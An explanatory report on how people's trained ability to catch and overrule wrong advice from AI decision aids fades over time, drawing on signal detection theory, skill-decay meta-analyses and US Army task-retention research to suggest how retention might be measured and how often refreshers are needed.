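# How fast trained judgment about AI advice fades, and how often to retrain it

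## What reliance training teaches and how its loss is measured

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or an action to a person, who may accept the recommendation or overrule it. Some aids run on AI models, and others are simpler automation, such as an alarm or a route planner. Every aid is sometimes wrong. Calibrated reliance means following the aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, and reliance training is instruction or practice meant to teach it. Like other trained skills, calibrated reliance can fade when it goes unused, which psychologists call skill decay. A refresher is a later, usually shorter session meant to restore or maintain the skill.

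This skill has begun to appear in law. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, people who oversee an AI system are expected to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to overtrust it, and override it when necessary. A person could meet these expectations at the end of a course and no longer meet them a year later. Almost no studies have retested people months after reliance training, so estimates of how fast the skill fades rely on related research: studies of soldiers forgetting drills, delayed tests of judgment training, studies of people working with imperfect automation, and experiments on the spacing of practice.

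### Four parts of the skill

For example, a staff officer in a logistics headquarters might receive about 40 recommended routes a week from an AI aid, one for each supply convoy, and either pass on or overrule each one. Doing this well depends on four things that could fade at different speeds.

The officer needs knowledge of the task itself, such as what a loaded truck can cross and how long a road takes in heavy rain. Without it, the officer has nothing to compare the aid's answer with, and an officer who no longer plans routes by hand may slowly lose it. The officer also needs to know where the aid errs. For example, it might treat a week-old bridge report as if it had come in that morning. Even an excellent route planner may not know this, and an officer who learns it can forget it, as drivers of partly automated cars seem to forget limits they never meet on the road. The third need is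 a habit of checking, which here means opening the bridge report and not just reading the recommended route. The fourth is a threshold for overruling the aid, which is how much doubt the officer needs before rejecting its answer.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make similar distinctions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, their review of how people handle false answers from chatbots. They separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). People can doubt an answer and never check it, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured the earlier steps, so when people followed bad advice it was often unclear which step had failed. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions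 of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. They improved both error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task, though the evidence is still thin.

People can pick up that kind of knowledge very quickly. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. The dot counts were identical, so participants could judge the answer only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. They found out immediately after each trial whether they had judged correctly. Over 50 trials with an ordinary confidence scale, the share of right answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. The median session took nine minutes. Learning was harder when high confidence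 meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of people in that condition had not learned the pattern by the end. The study did not test whether any of the learning would have lasted a week.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for studying how people catch AI errors. The signal is wrong advice. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrules, and F the share of right recommendations that the officer overrules needlessly. Then

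d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

The picture behind the formulas is simple. Every recommendation leaves the officer with some amount of doubt, and wrong ones leave more doubt on average. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average doubt that wrong advice raises and the average doubt that right advice raises. It measures override discrimination, the ability to tell wrong advice from right advice as shown by which recommendations a person overrules. The criterion, c, marks how much doubt it takes to trigger an override, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. A higher c means fewer overrides of every kind. (The formulas assume that doubt varies equally for right and wrong advice, which real judgments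 only approximate.)

Suppose that just after training the officer overrules 80% of wrong recommendations (H = 0.80) and 10% of right ones (F = 0.10). Then d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Some months later H is 0.50 and F is 0.05, so d′ is 1.64 and c is 0.82. The officer has become more reluctant to overrule and has lost some ability to tell good advice from bad. If the officer had only become more reluctant, d′ would still be 2.12, and a criterion of 0.82 would give an H of about 0.60 and an F of about 0.03.

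The table compares these cases with two more. Its last column gives the number of overrides a week if the officer sees 40 recommendations and 1 in 200 is wrong.

| State of the officer | H | F | d′ | c | Overrides a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 4.1 |
| Later, with some discrimination lost | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 2.1 |
| Discrimination intact, threshold equally high | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 0.82 | 1.3 |
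| Discrimination intact, threshold raised less | 0.68 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| Skill intact, but 40% of recommendations accepted unchecked | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

A commander who watched only the override rate would see it fall from about four a week to about two, but could not tell whether the officer now catches 50% of the aid's errors or 68%. When errors are this rare, nearly every override is needless, so the override rate mostly measures F and gives almost no information about H.

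H alone is no better. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, news headlines, deepfake videos and other material with an AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with a person and was wrong, the person kept to their own answer 80% of the time, which matches the freshly trained officer's H. But when the AI disagreed and was right, people still kept to their own answer 66% of the time. Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.43. These people mostly stuck to their first opinion, and that happens to look like vigilance whenever the aid is wrong. (Berger and colleagues count following right advice as the hit, so their criterion carries the opposite sign.)

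A questionnaire also cannot replace measuring behaviour. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people predicted which students would drop out of university. The trust they reported in the AI correlated only weakly with how they acted on its advice.

The last row of the table shows an officer who has forgotten nothing but accepts four in ten recommendations without reading them. This officer's d′ and c are almost the same as those of an officer whose knowledge has faded. To tell the two apart, a test also has to record whether the officer opened the underlying reports.

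### Why the two losses need different refreshers

If only the threshold has risen, moving it back restores the whole skill, returning H to 0.80 and F to 0.10. For the officer whose d′ has dropped to 1.64, urging more suspicion can bring H back to 0.80, but F then climbs to about 0.21. This officer catches as many errors as before but needlessly overrules about eight good routes a week, up from four. Renewed instruction in where the aid goes wrong, with right and wrong recommendations side by side, or renewed practice in planning routes would help.

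Thresholds seem easy to shift without changing discrimination. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed more than 300,000 judgments of skin lesions that 803 people made through a medical image-labelling app, in blocks of 80 images. People called melanoma more readily in the block after one with feedback in which half the images showed it, and less readily after one with feedback in which only a fifth did. Their ability to tell melanoma from other lesions hardly changed in either case. The shift showed no sign of fading when the next block came a day or more later, though the study lasted only six days and involved no AI advice. A short session with plenty of seeded errors (known wrong items placed among the rest) might therefore reset an officer's threshold for a while, but it is unlikely to rebuild lost knowledge.

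A higher threshold isn't always a loss, either. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI use, give the standard rule that the best threshold depends on the odds that the advice is right and the stakes on each side. With 1 recommendation in 200 wrong and d′ at 2.12, the freshly trained officer's criterion of 0.22 is best if handling a wrong route correctly matters about 125 times as much as handling a right one correctly. The higher criterion of 0.82 is best if the ratio is about 35. Trainers therefore need to settle how much harm a bad route would do before they can tell whether the officer has become careless or sensible, and whether to call the change decay.

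### What a retention test requires

Estimating the two numbers also takes a fair amount of data. With 20 wrong and 20 right recommendations in each test, the drop in d′ from 2.12 to 1.64 is smaller than its own standard error. For one officer's drop to reach twice its standard error, each test would need about 190 recommendations of each kind. Live work, with one wrong recommendation every five weeks, would take about 18 years to supply the 190 wrong ones, so researchers have to use seeded errors and average over many people. In a short test, an officer may also catch every error, which gives an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds half a case to the hits and one to the number of errors, so 20 out of 20 counts as 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. The same correction applies to F.

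Seeding a test with many errors and giving feedback on them can shift the threshold the test is supposed to measure. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. The cancerous share of the remaining images stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the cancerous share of the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images and raised more false alarms. Leaving feedback out is probably safer, since the blocks without feedback in Wolfe's data had no significant effect on the block that followed.

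A retention test also needs a score from before training. Suppose the officer's d′ was 1.16 before training and rose by 0.96 to 2.12. The later fall to 1.64 then erased half of that gain. The retention interval is the time between the end of training and the test. Here it equals the half-loss time, which is the time it takes to lose half the gain from training. If the officer had started at 1.60, the same fall would have left almost none of the gain.

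### How a skill goes unused in daily work

Skill decay concerns skills that people do not use, and the officer uses the aid every day. But what the officer practises every day is mostly accepting good recommendations. Overruling a bad one needs an override opportunity, an occasion on which the aid is wrong and the user could notice. If every error is noticeable, the expected gap between opportunities is

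1 ÷ (recommendations per week × error rate).

If the officer receives 40 recommendations a week and 1 in 200 is wrong, the officer gets a chance to practice catching an error every 5 weeks on average. If the aid improves so that only 1 in 2,000 is wrong, that chance comes every 50 weeks.

These are averages, and individual officers will vary widely by chance. If errors fall at random, about 9% of officers using the first aid will encounter no errors in a 12-week stretch. With the better aid, 79% will encounter none in 12 weeks, and more than a third will encounter none in 50 weeks. Two officers who finished the same course together can therefore have had quite different amounts of practice a year later.

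The officer also has to find out about an error to learn from it. If the officer approves a bad route and the convoy gets through anyway, nobody discovers the error, and the officer gets no corrective practice. When only half of the errors are discovered, the gap between usable lessons doubles, to 10 weeks for the first decision aid and 100 weeks for the second.

If the officer does get feedback on both needless overrides and missed bad routes, most of it will show that the aid was right. At the freshly trained rates, the officer needlessly overrules about four good routes a week and misses a bad one about once in 25 weeks, or roughly a hundred needless overrides for every miss. Wolfe suggests that something like this drove the results with skin lesions: when targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, and people respond by raising fewer of them.

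Experiments on visual search point the same way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets that were either rare or present about as often as absent. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on sensitivity. Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true figure may be lower, and searching an image of a suitcase for a weapon is a different task from judging a recommended route. Still, an officer's threshold would probably shift over months of nearly faultless advice.

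### Losses that are not decay

Two things besides forgetting can produce the same poor test score. Users who come to trust an aid that seldom fails may check and overrule it less, even if they have forgotten nothing. If the underlying model changes, cues that users remember correctly can become wrong, because the aid no longer errs where it used to.

A refresher may do little about the first. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. An officer who does badly on a busy shift but well in a quiet room the next morning probably has a workload problem.

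*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates what can happen when a model changes. Participants in an online game sorted 150 objects with an AI's help and learned which kinds of object it got wrong. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Where the improved version made new kinds of error, people and AI together scored lower than they would have with the old version, because participants had to relearn the pattern of errors.

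In the game, the researchers chose a fixed point for the change, but users of commercial models may get no notice when a model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell online access to their models and found only two that published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently stood for. An armed force can avoid this problem by running a frozen copy of a model on its own machines. If it rents access instead, its trainers would do well to keep a set of the aid's old recommendations. An officer who still catches the errors in those but misses the errors in current ones has kept the trained skill and needs to learn the new model.

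## Meta-analyses of skill loss after non-use

There are too few follow-up studies of reliance training to pool, but researchers have pooled hundreds of studies of other skills, from resuscitation to tracking a moving dot, to estimate average rates of loss. Those rates are the natural first guess at how quickly an officer will lose the skill of catching an aid's errors if they don't practise it after the course.

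A retention meta-analysis starts from studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. Because the studies score people in seconds, errors or points, the analyst converts each result to a common unit:

d = (average at the retention test − average at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a class averages 80 points at the end of training and 74 points three months later, and the standard deviation (SD) is 12 points. Then d is −0.5, and the average member now scores at what was the class's 31st percentile at the end of training. To see how d changes with the retention interval, the analyst gives larger studies more weight and either averages studies with similar intervals or fits a line whose slope is the loss per month. Either way, the one-week and one-year results come mostly from different people doing different tasks,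 so a gap between them may be due to the tasks and not the time.

### Average losses by length of interval

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected 189 data points from 53 articles. They found that skill loss grew from a d of −0.01 just after training to −1.4 after more than a year without use. A d of −1.4 puts the average person at about the 8th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

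The researchers dropped 11 outliers and sorted the other 178 data points into eight groups by interval. On average, people had already lost about 1 SD within a week, but those tested after one to three months had lost less. In a doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) reran the analysis on studies from the same era but kept only motor skills, meaning skills shown through a physical action other than speech. The table gives both sets of averages, with the number of data points in brackets.

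| Time since training | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, motor skills scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | +0.02 (3) | – |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

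The wide gaps between the columns beyond 90 days are based on very few data points, but the first-week gap of 0.88 SD is based on about 90 data points in each column. Tatel suggests that the first-week gap probably arose because the 1998 sample included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget within days. If so, motor skills are a poor guide to how fast mental skills fade early on.

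Arthur and colleagues also compared kinds of task, with all intervals pooled. Cognitive tasks, which involve perception, problem solving or decisions, had an average d of −1.15, against −0.75 for physical tasks. Accuracy scores fell by 1.00 and speed scores by 0.32. Artificial laboratory tasks lost slightly more than natural ones (0.98 against 0.93), a difference too small to matter. Because these categories overlap heavily, it is hard to tell which features made people forget. A third of the data points (61 of 178) came from tasks that were cognitive, artificial, continuous and scored for accuracy.

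Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, looked only at research relevant to workplace training and found milder losses. Across 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, the average d was −0.38. It was −0.08 for gaps of less than a day and between −0.24 and −0.84 for longer ones, with no clear linear relation between the length of the gap and the loss. The sample had no interval beyond 180 days, so it offers little evidence about losses over a year. When Wang entered several factors into a regression together, however, longer gaps and heavier cognitive demands were both associated with greater loss. Tasks with moderate cognitive and minimal physical demands showed the most decay, and reviewing recommended routes on a screen fits that description fairly well.

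### Monthly rates and half-loss times

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), Tatel's journal article with Phillip Ackerman, draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, all on motor skills. Tatel and Ackerman fitted lines to the data instead of sorting intervals into groups. People lost 0.08 SD a month on measures of accuracy, and 0.06 SD a month on measures of speed and on mixed measures of speed and accuracy. They had lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

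It is tempting to link the rate and the half-loss time by simple multiplication. For accuracy, 0.08 × 6.5 is 0.52 SD. If that is half the gain, training must have raised scores by about 1.04 SD. But the dissertation puts the average gain at 1.49 SD. The simple calculation assumes that the loss starts from zero, and the fitted line does not. It starts at a loss of 0.25 SD. The half-loss time is therefore

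(half the training gain − starting loss) ÷ monthly loss

For accuracy, the formula gives (0.745 − 0.25) ÷ 0.08, or 6.2 months. The published figure is 6.5 months, and the difference comes from rounding and small differences between the two datasets. For speed the formula gives about 13 months, and for mixed measures about 11.

| Measure | Training gain (SD) | Starting loss (SD) | Monthly loss (SD) | Half-loss time (months) | Gain implied if loss started from zero (SD) |
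|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 6.5 | 1.04 |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 13 | 1.56 |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 11 | 1.32 |

The starting loss of a quarter of an SD is an extrapolation to zero days, because Tatel accepted only intervals of at least 24 hours. It probably reflects a quick early drop that a straight line cannot fit, rather than an instant loss when training stops. Part of it may also come from comparing people's last attempt in training, when they were warmed up, with their first attempt at the retention test, when they were not.

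Tatel also tried fitting curves. For speed and mixed measures, they fit no better than a straight line. For accuracy they fit better, but they implied that skill eventually recovers without practice, so Tatel rejected them and kept the line. That was reasonable, but it leaves the true shape of the decline uncertain. The line predicts an accuracy loss of 2.12 SD at 24 months, although training gained only 1.49 SD. From about 16 months, it would put people below their accuracy before training, so real losses presumably level off before then.

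The line is also based on little data for long retention intervals. Nearly half of the 493 intervals in the dissertation's main sample were shorter than a week. Only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year.

Results also varied widely among studies with the same interval. For accuracy, the length of the interval explained only about 14% of the variation between results. The average loss at six months is 0.72 SD, but the true loss varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.65. If that variation follows a bell curve, the true results of 95% of comparable studies would range from an improvement of about half an SD to a loss of about 2 SD. The average is fairly well established, but it is a poor guide to any single skill, which is why armed forces have tried to predict forgetting task by task.

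### What may change the rate

Tatel and Ackerman name four possible influences on the rate of skill loss: the type of task, its complexity, chances to perform it during the interval, and the instructions people receive. Most of the effects were statistically significant for some measures but not for others.

The type of task made the clearest difference. In the dissertation's models, accuracy fell by about 0.16 SD a month on laboratory tasks and about 0.05 SD a month on real-world tasks, perhaps because people care more about keeping a skill they expect to use. The real-world line starts lower, so the gap at six months is smaller than the rates suggest, with a loss of about 1.1 SD on laboratory tasks and 0.6 SD on real-world tasks. For military and transport tasks, which Tatel combined because data were scarce, accuracy is almost flat after the initial drop, while speed falls by about 0.14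 SD a month. These estimates rest on only 66 results for accuracy and 22 for speed, so neither is a safe basis for planning.

Skill at more complex tasks tended to fade more slowly, possibly because these tasks take more effort to learn and so leave a stronger memory. But the laboratory tasks were also the simpler ones, so the data cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of the laboratory setting.

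Meta-analyses only partly support the long-held view in narrative reviews that people retain continuous tasks, such as keeping a sight on a moving target, better than fixed sequences, such as stripping a rifle. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, Wang found the pattern the reviews described, and Tatel found that pattern clearly only for mixed measures. Many jobs contain both kinds of task. The officer, for example, follows a fixed routine to open reports, then makes an open-ended judgment about the route.

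Chances to perform the skill matter most for someone who still meets an occasional bad recommendation. Tatel counted an earlier retention test, access to a simulator or a relevant placement as such a chance. With such chances, accuracy fell by only about 0.02 SD a month, against 0.08 without them, and Tatel concludes that occasional performance probably helps. In the full model, however, the line for people with chances to perform starts at a loss of 0.80 SD, and the line for those without starts at 0.21. At six months, those with chances to perform were therefore further below their end-of-training level (0.92 SD against 0.69), and the lines cross only at about ten months. Practice is unlikely to have caused the larger early loss. More likely, the two groups of studies covered different skills, in which case the slower decline may not be due to practice either. Experiments that randomly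 assign people to practise or not provide better evidence.

### Relearning during the test

People recover a faded skill quickly once they start using it again. In one of the earliest retention studies, which Tatel recounts, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself in 11 days. Quick recovery makes refresher training easier, but it can distort a retention test because people may regain some of the skill while taking it.

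Retention tests can understate skill loss because people relearn during the test. Suppose a trainee finished a course with 90% of answers correct. After a long break, the trainee scores 60% on the first block of ten questions, then 80%, 90% and 90% on the next three. The loss is 30 points on the first block but only 10 when averaged over the whole test. Tatel used the first trial or block wherever a study reported it, but many studies gave only a single score for the whole test. Of the 1,352 results in the dissertation, 378 showed people doing better at the retention test than at the end of training, and 122 of those came after gaps of more than a week. Few skills improve over a week or more without practice, so relearning probably accounts for some of these gains, and the true rates of loss may be higher than the published ones.

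*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people learned four tasks, two based on air traffic control and two on searching displays and memory, and returned after a month. The conclusions about decay depended on how the same performances were measured and analysed, especially where people were relearning.

The first attempt matters most when testing whether an officer can still overrule an aid, because on the job the officer meets a wrong recommendation only about once in five weeks, with no run of easy errors beforehand to practise on. A test of 40 seeded errors with feedback after each would therefore overstate the officer's skill, since the officer could relearn during the test. Leaving out the feedback would remove much of that opportunity, and researchers could also score the first few wrong recommendations separately. One officer's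 response to a single error is weak evidence, but the share of 200 officers who catch the first error is a usable estimate of H, the proportion of wrong recommendations overruled.

### Trading speed for accuracy

People can usually make fewer mistakes by slowing down, or finish sooner by accepting more mistakes. Someone who notices that their skill has faded may take more care and stay as accurate as before, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would report no loss. In Tatel's data, 16 of the 122 puzzling improvements came from studies where the other measure had got worse, meaning people had become faster but less accurate, or more accurate but slower. Across studies that reported both measures, losses in speed and accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, so a study that measured only one could easily have missed most of the decline.

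Instructions seem to affect the results for the same reason. When researchers told people to be accurate, accuracy fell by 0.08 SD a month. When they stressed speed, or both speed and accuracy, it fell by about 0.16 SD a month. Tatel doubts that the instructions change how fast a skill fades, and thinks it more likely that people balance speed and care differently when they return to the task.

An officer might similarly need two minutes to check a route just after training and six minutes a year later. In an untimed test, d′ would look unchanged, but on a busy shift with 40 routes to clear, the officer would have to skip or rush checks. A retention test should therefore record the time spent on each recommendation or set the same realistic time limit at both sessions.

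### Applying the rates to override discrimination

The half-loss time of 6.5 months for accuracy can serve as a starting estimate for override discrimination, but it was not measured on that skill. Tatel required every task to involve a significant physical action, and excluded multiple-choice tests, letter detection and visual search. The officer has learned when to click "reject", which is a judgment rather than a physical skill. The 1998 analysis did include cognitive tasks, but Arthur and colleagues note that it did not focus on the ability to tell stimuli apart and classify them. They suggest that later researchers check whether such skills fade at a different rate.

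Some findings suggest that override discrimination fades faster than motor skills. Cognitive tasks showed larger losses in the 1998 data, the largest losses in Wang's data came from mostly mental tasks, and the first-week drop nearly disappeared when Tatel removed the non-motor tasks. But judging routes is a complex, real-world task, and tasks of that kind showed smaller losses. The officer also judges an answer already on the screen, which is closer to recognition than recall, and Arthur and colleagues found slightly smaller losses on recognition tests than on recall tests (0.85 against 0.96). Faster fading seems more likely, but none of these comparisons involved advice from a machine.

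"Accuracy" also means something different in these studies. It is usually a percentage correct, a count of errors or a distance from a target, and none of these separates discrimination from readiness to overrule. When 1 recommendation in 200 is wrong, the freshly trained officer handles about 90% of recommendations correctly. Later, the officer's d′ has dropped from 2.12 to 1.64, but the officer also overrules less. Having fewer needless overrides raises the percentage correct to about 95%, so the score improves even though discrimination has worsened.

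A trainer also cannot subtract the monthly rate directly from d′, because the 0.08 SD loss is measured against the spread of scores between people, while d′ is measured against the noise within one person's judgments. Converting between them requires knowing how much trained officers differ from each other in d′.

The half-loss time looks easier to transfer because it concerns a share of the gain. If it holds, an officer whose d′ rose from 1.16 to 2.12 in training would be back at 1.64 after about six and a half months. But this assumes that people who gained more also lose more each month. If they instead lose a fixed amount, the half-loss time depends on the size of the gain relative to the variation between officers. If the standard deviation of d′ among trained officers is 0.5, the gain of 0.96 is 1.92 SD, and Tatel's starting loss and monthly rate give a half-loss time of about nine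 months. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the gain is 0.96 SD and the half-loss time is about three months. Tatel tested whether the size of the training gain affected the rate of loss, but reports only that the results "were not illuminating".

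## Army and NATO research on which tasks soldiers forget

Soldiers learn dozens of tasks and forget them at very different speeds, and ordinary service may give them no practice. Gawron points out in *The Doing* (2019) that some military tasks may never come up for real in anyone's career, yet soldiers have to stay ready for them. Units have little time for refreshers, so practicing a task that soldiers still remember takes time away from one they have forgotten. NATO research group HFM-292 published a review in January 2023 that covers predictors of skill fade, cognitive and decision skills, and ways of managing the loss.

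In the early 1980s, the US Army Research Institute funded a three-year project to predict forgetting for individual tasks. The project produced a questionnaire that trainers could fill in by hand, which Rose, Radtke and colleagues (1985) published in *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention*. They write that trainers had previously relied on "best guess" estimates of what to retrain and when.

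### The ten questions

Someone who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it, and each answer earns points. The higher the total, the more slowly soldiers are expected to forget the task. Two of the questions are about job aids, which are checklists, cards or on-screen prompts that save the user from having to remember the steps.

The last two columns of the table show the method applied to the logistics officer's task of deciding whether to overrule a recommended route. The officer works from memory in one version and, in the other, has a card that lists which reports to open, how old a bridge report may be, and how to compare a bridge's weight limit with the heaviest truck. The ratings are illustrative, and another rater might choose differently.

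| Question | Answers and points | From memory | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the task have a job aid? | Yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. How good is the job aid? | Excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 | – | 25 |
| 3. How many steps are there? | One 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more than ten 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 4. Must the steps follow a set order? | None 10, all 5, some 0 | 0 | 0 |
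| 5. Does the task itself show whether each step is right? | All steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 6. Is there a time limit? | No 40, easy to meet 35, hard to meet 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 7. How much thinking does it take? | Almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8. How many facts must the soldier memorise? | None 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more than eight 0 | 13 | 18 |
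| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | No facts 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 | 12 | 31 |
| 10. How much motor skill does it take? | None 2, a little 0, considerable 16, very great 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **140** |

Raters skip question 2 if there is no job aid, questions 4 and 5 if the task has only one step, and questions 3 to 5 if the job aid is excellent.

The officer's task has about five steps: open the bridge report, check its date, compare the bridge's limit with the trucks, check the road times against the weather forecast, and accept or reject the route. The officer can do the checks in any order but has to decide last, so only part of the order is fixed. The thinking counts as complex, a rating Rose and colleagues reserve for choices based on "subtle but discrete clues", such as telling types of aircraft apart. The rating stays the same with the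 card because, according to Rose and colleagues, job aids help less with higher thought than with memorised procedures. But the card leaves the officer with fewer and easier facts to remember, which adds 24 points to the 26 for the card itself.

The trainer then looks up the total in a printed table to find what share of soldiers should still be able to do the task. One table covers every week up to 26 weeks, and another covers every month up to a year. The formula behind them appears in a companion report by Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985), *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*:

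share still able (%) = 100 × ((total − 80) ÷ 100)^(weeks ÷ 8)

Subtracting 80 from the total gives the predicted percentage of people who can still do the task after eight weeks. That share falls by the same proportion every further eight weeks. The total for the officers with a checklist is 140, so 60% of them should still manage the task after eight weeks and 36% (60% of 60%) after sixteen.

| Weeks without practice | From memory (total 90) | With checklist (total 140) |
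|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 32% | 77% |
| 8 | 10% | 60% |
| 16 | 1% | 36% |
| 26 | Under 1% | 19% |
| 52 | Under 1% | 4% |

By this formula, half of the officers working from memory would fail after about two and a half weeks, and half of those with the checklist after about eleven weeks.

The predictions depend heavily on a few answers. If a rater called the thinking simple instead of complex, both totals would rise by 25 points, and the predicted share of officers with a checklist who can still do the task after 26 weeks would rise from 19% to 59%. The time limit matters even more. Under the manual, raters judge a task as soldiers meet it in a test, and a test in a quiet room might allow plenty of time. If the test simulated a busy shift and the limit became hard to meet, the total for officers with a checklist would drop to 105 points, which predicts that 25% could still do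 the task after eight weeks. The total for those working from memory would drop to 55 points, and the formula gives no meaningful value below 80.

### How accurate the predictions were

Rose and colleagues set the points using 54 infantry and basic-training tasks. They compared raters' answers about each task with the share of soldiers who could still do it about two months after training. The answers accounted for 79% of the differences between tasks in that share.

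The researchers had very little data on job aids, though. Only 5 of the 54 tasks used one, and none of those was excellent, so they chose the 56 points for an excellent job aid themselves. Those points plus the single point for having a job aid equal the highest possible score on the three questions the rater skips. The researchers also had no task that required very complex thinking. About half of the checklist's 50-point advantage therefore has weak support, even if its direction is plausible.

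The main check of the method used 22 howitzer crew tasks, such as aligning a telescope and choosing ammunition. The researchers trained about 140 soldiers until each had done every task correctly, then tested groups of them two, four and six months later.

| Time since training | Average share who passed | Average predicted share | Correlation across the 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 71% | 0.91 |
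| 4 months | 60% | 53% | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 79% | 41% | 0.71 |

The correlations show that the method ranked the tasks fairly well, and a commander needs that ranking to choose between them. The method was much worse at predicting how many soldiers would pass at six months. For a test of an aiming instrument, it predicted that 4% would pass, and 70% did.

That failure is hard to interpret because many of the soldiers had kept practising. Depending on the task and the interval, about 30% to 80% reported individual training since the previous test, and many had also taken the earlier tests. The six-month results are therefore a poor test of what happens to an unused skill. The project had no retention data beyond six months, so the second half of the one-year table is extrapolation.

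The two-month correlation of 0.91 probably overstates the method's accuracy as well. Rose and colleagues report trying several dozen forgetting curves and keeping the one that best fitted the artillery results at two and four months. They also added the question about time limits after finding that they had overestimated how many soldiers would pass the timed artillery tasks, and then recalculated the points with those tasks included. They call the comparison a "true" test, saying they had not used the artillery tasks to develop the scoring, but a fair test would need new tasks and new soldiers.

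A simpler measure, the share of soldiers who passed a task on their first attempt before any instruction in the study, predicted later retention about as well as the questionnaire, with correlations of 0.80, 0.64 and 0.75 at the three tests. Rose and colleagues preferred the questionnaire because testing large groups of soldiers is expensive. A reliance course that begins with a test would produce first-attempt scores anyway. If most officers taking that test miss errors caused by old bridge reports, later checks for forgetting could sensibly start with those errors.

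The US Navy later borrowed the questions. In *Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training*, Sayala, Carey and Stoloff (2010) had panels of senior staff rate about 100 skills from three naval trades. The scores agreed fairly well with the panels' opinions about which skills were very likely to fade within six months, with a correlation of 0.70 in the expected direction. But the same people supplied both the scores and the opinions, and nobody tested any sailors. Sayala and colleagues listed performance tests as a next step.

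Stothard and Nicholson (2001) critiqued the method in a report for Australia's defence science agency and proposed ways to develop it. They also examined a model of retention that covers relearning, which the American formula leaves out.

### Judgment on a pass-or-fail scale

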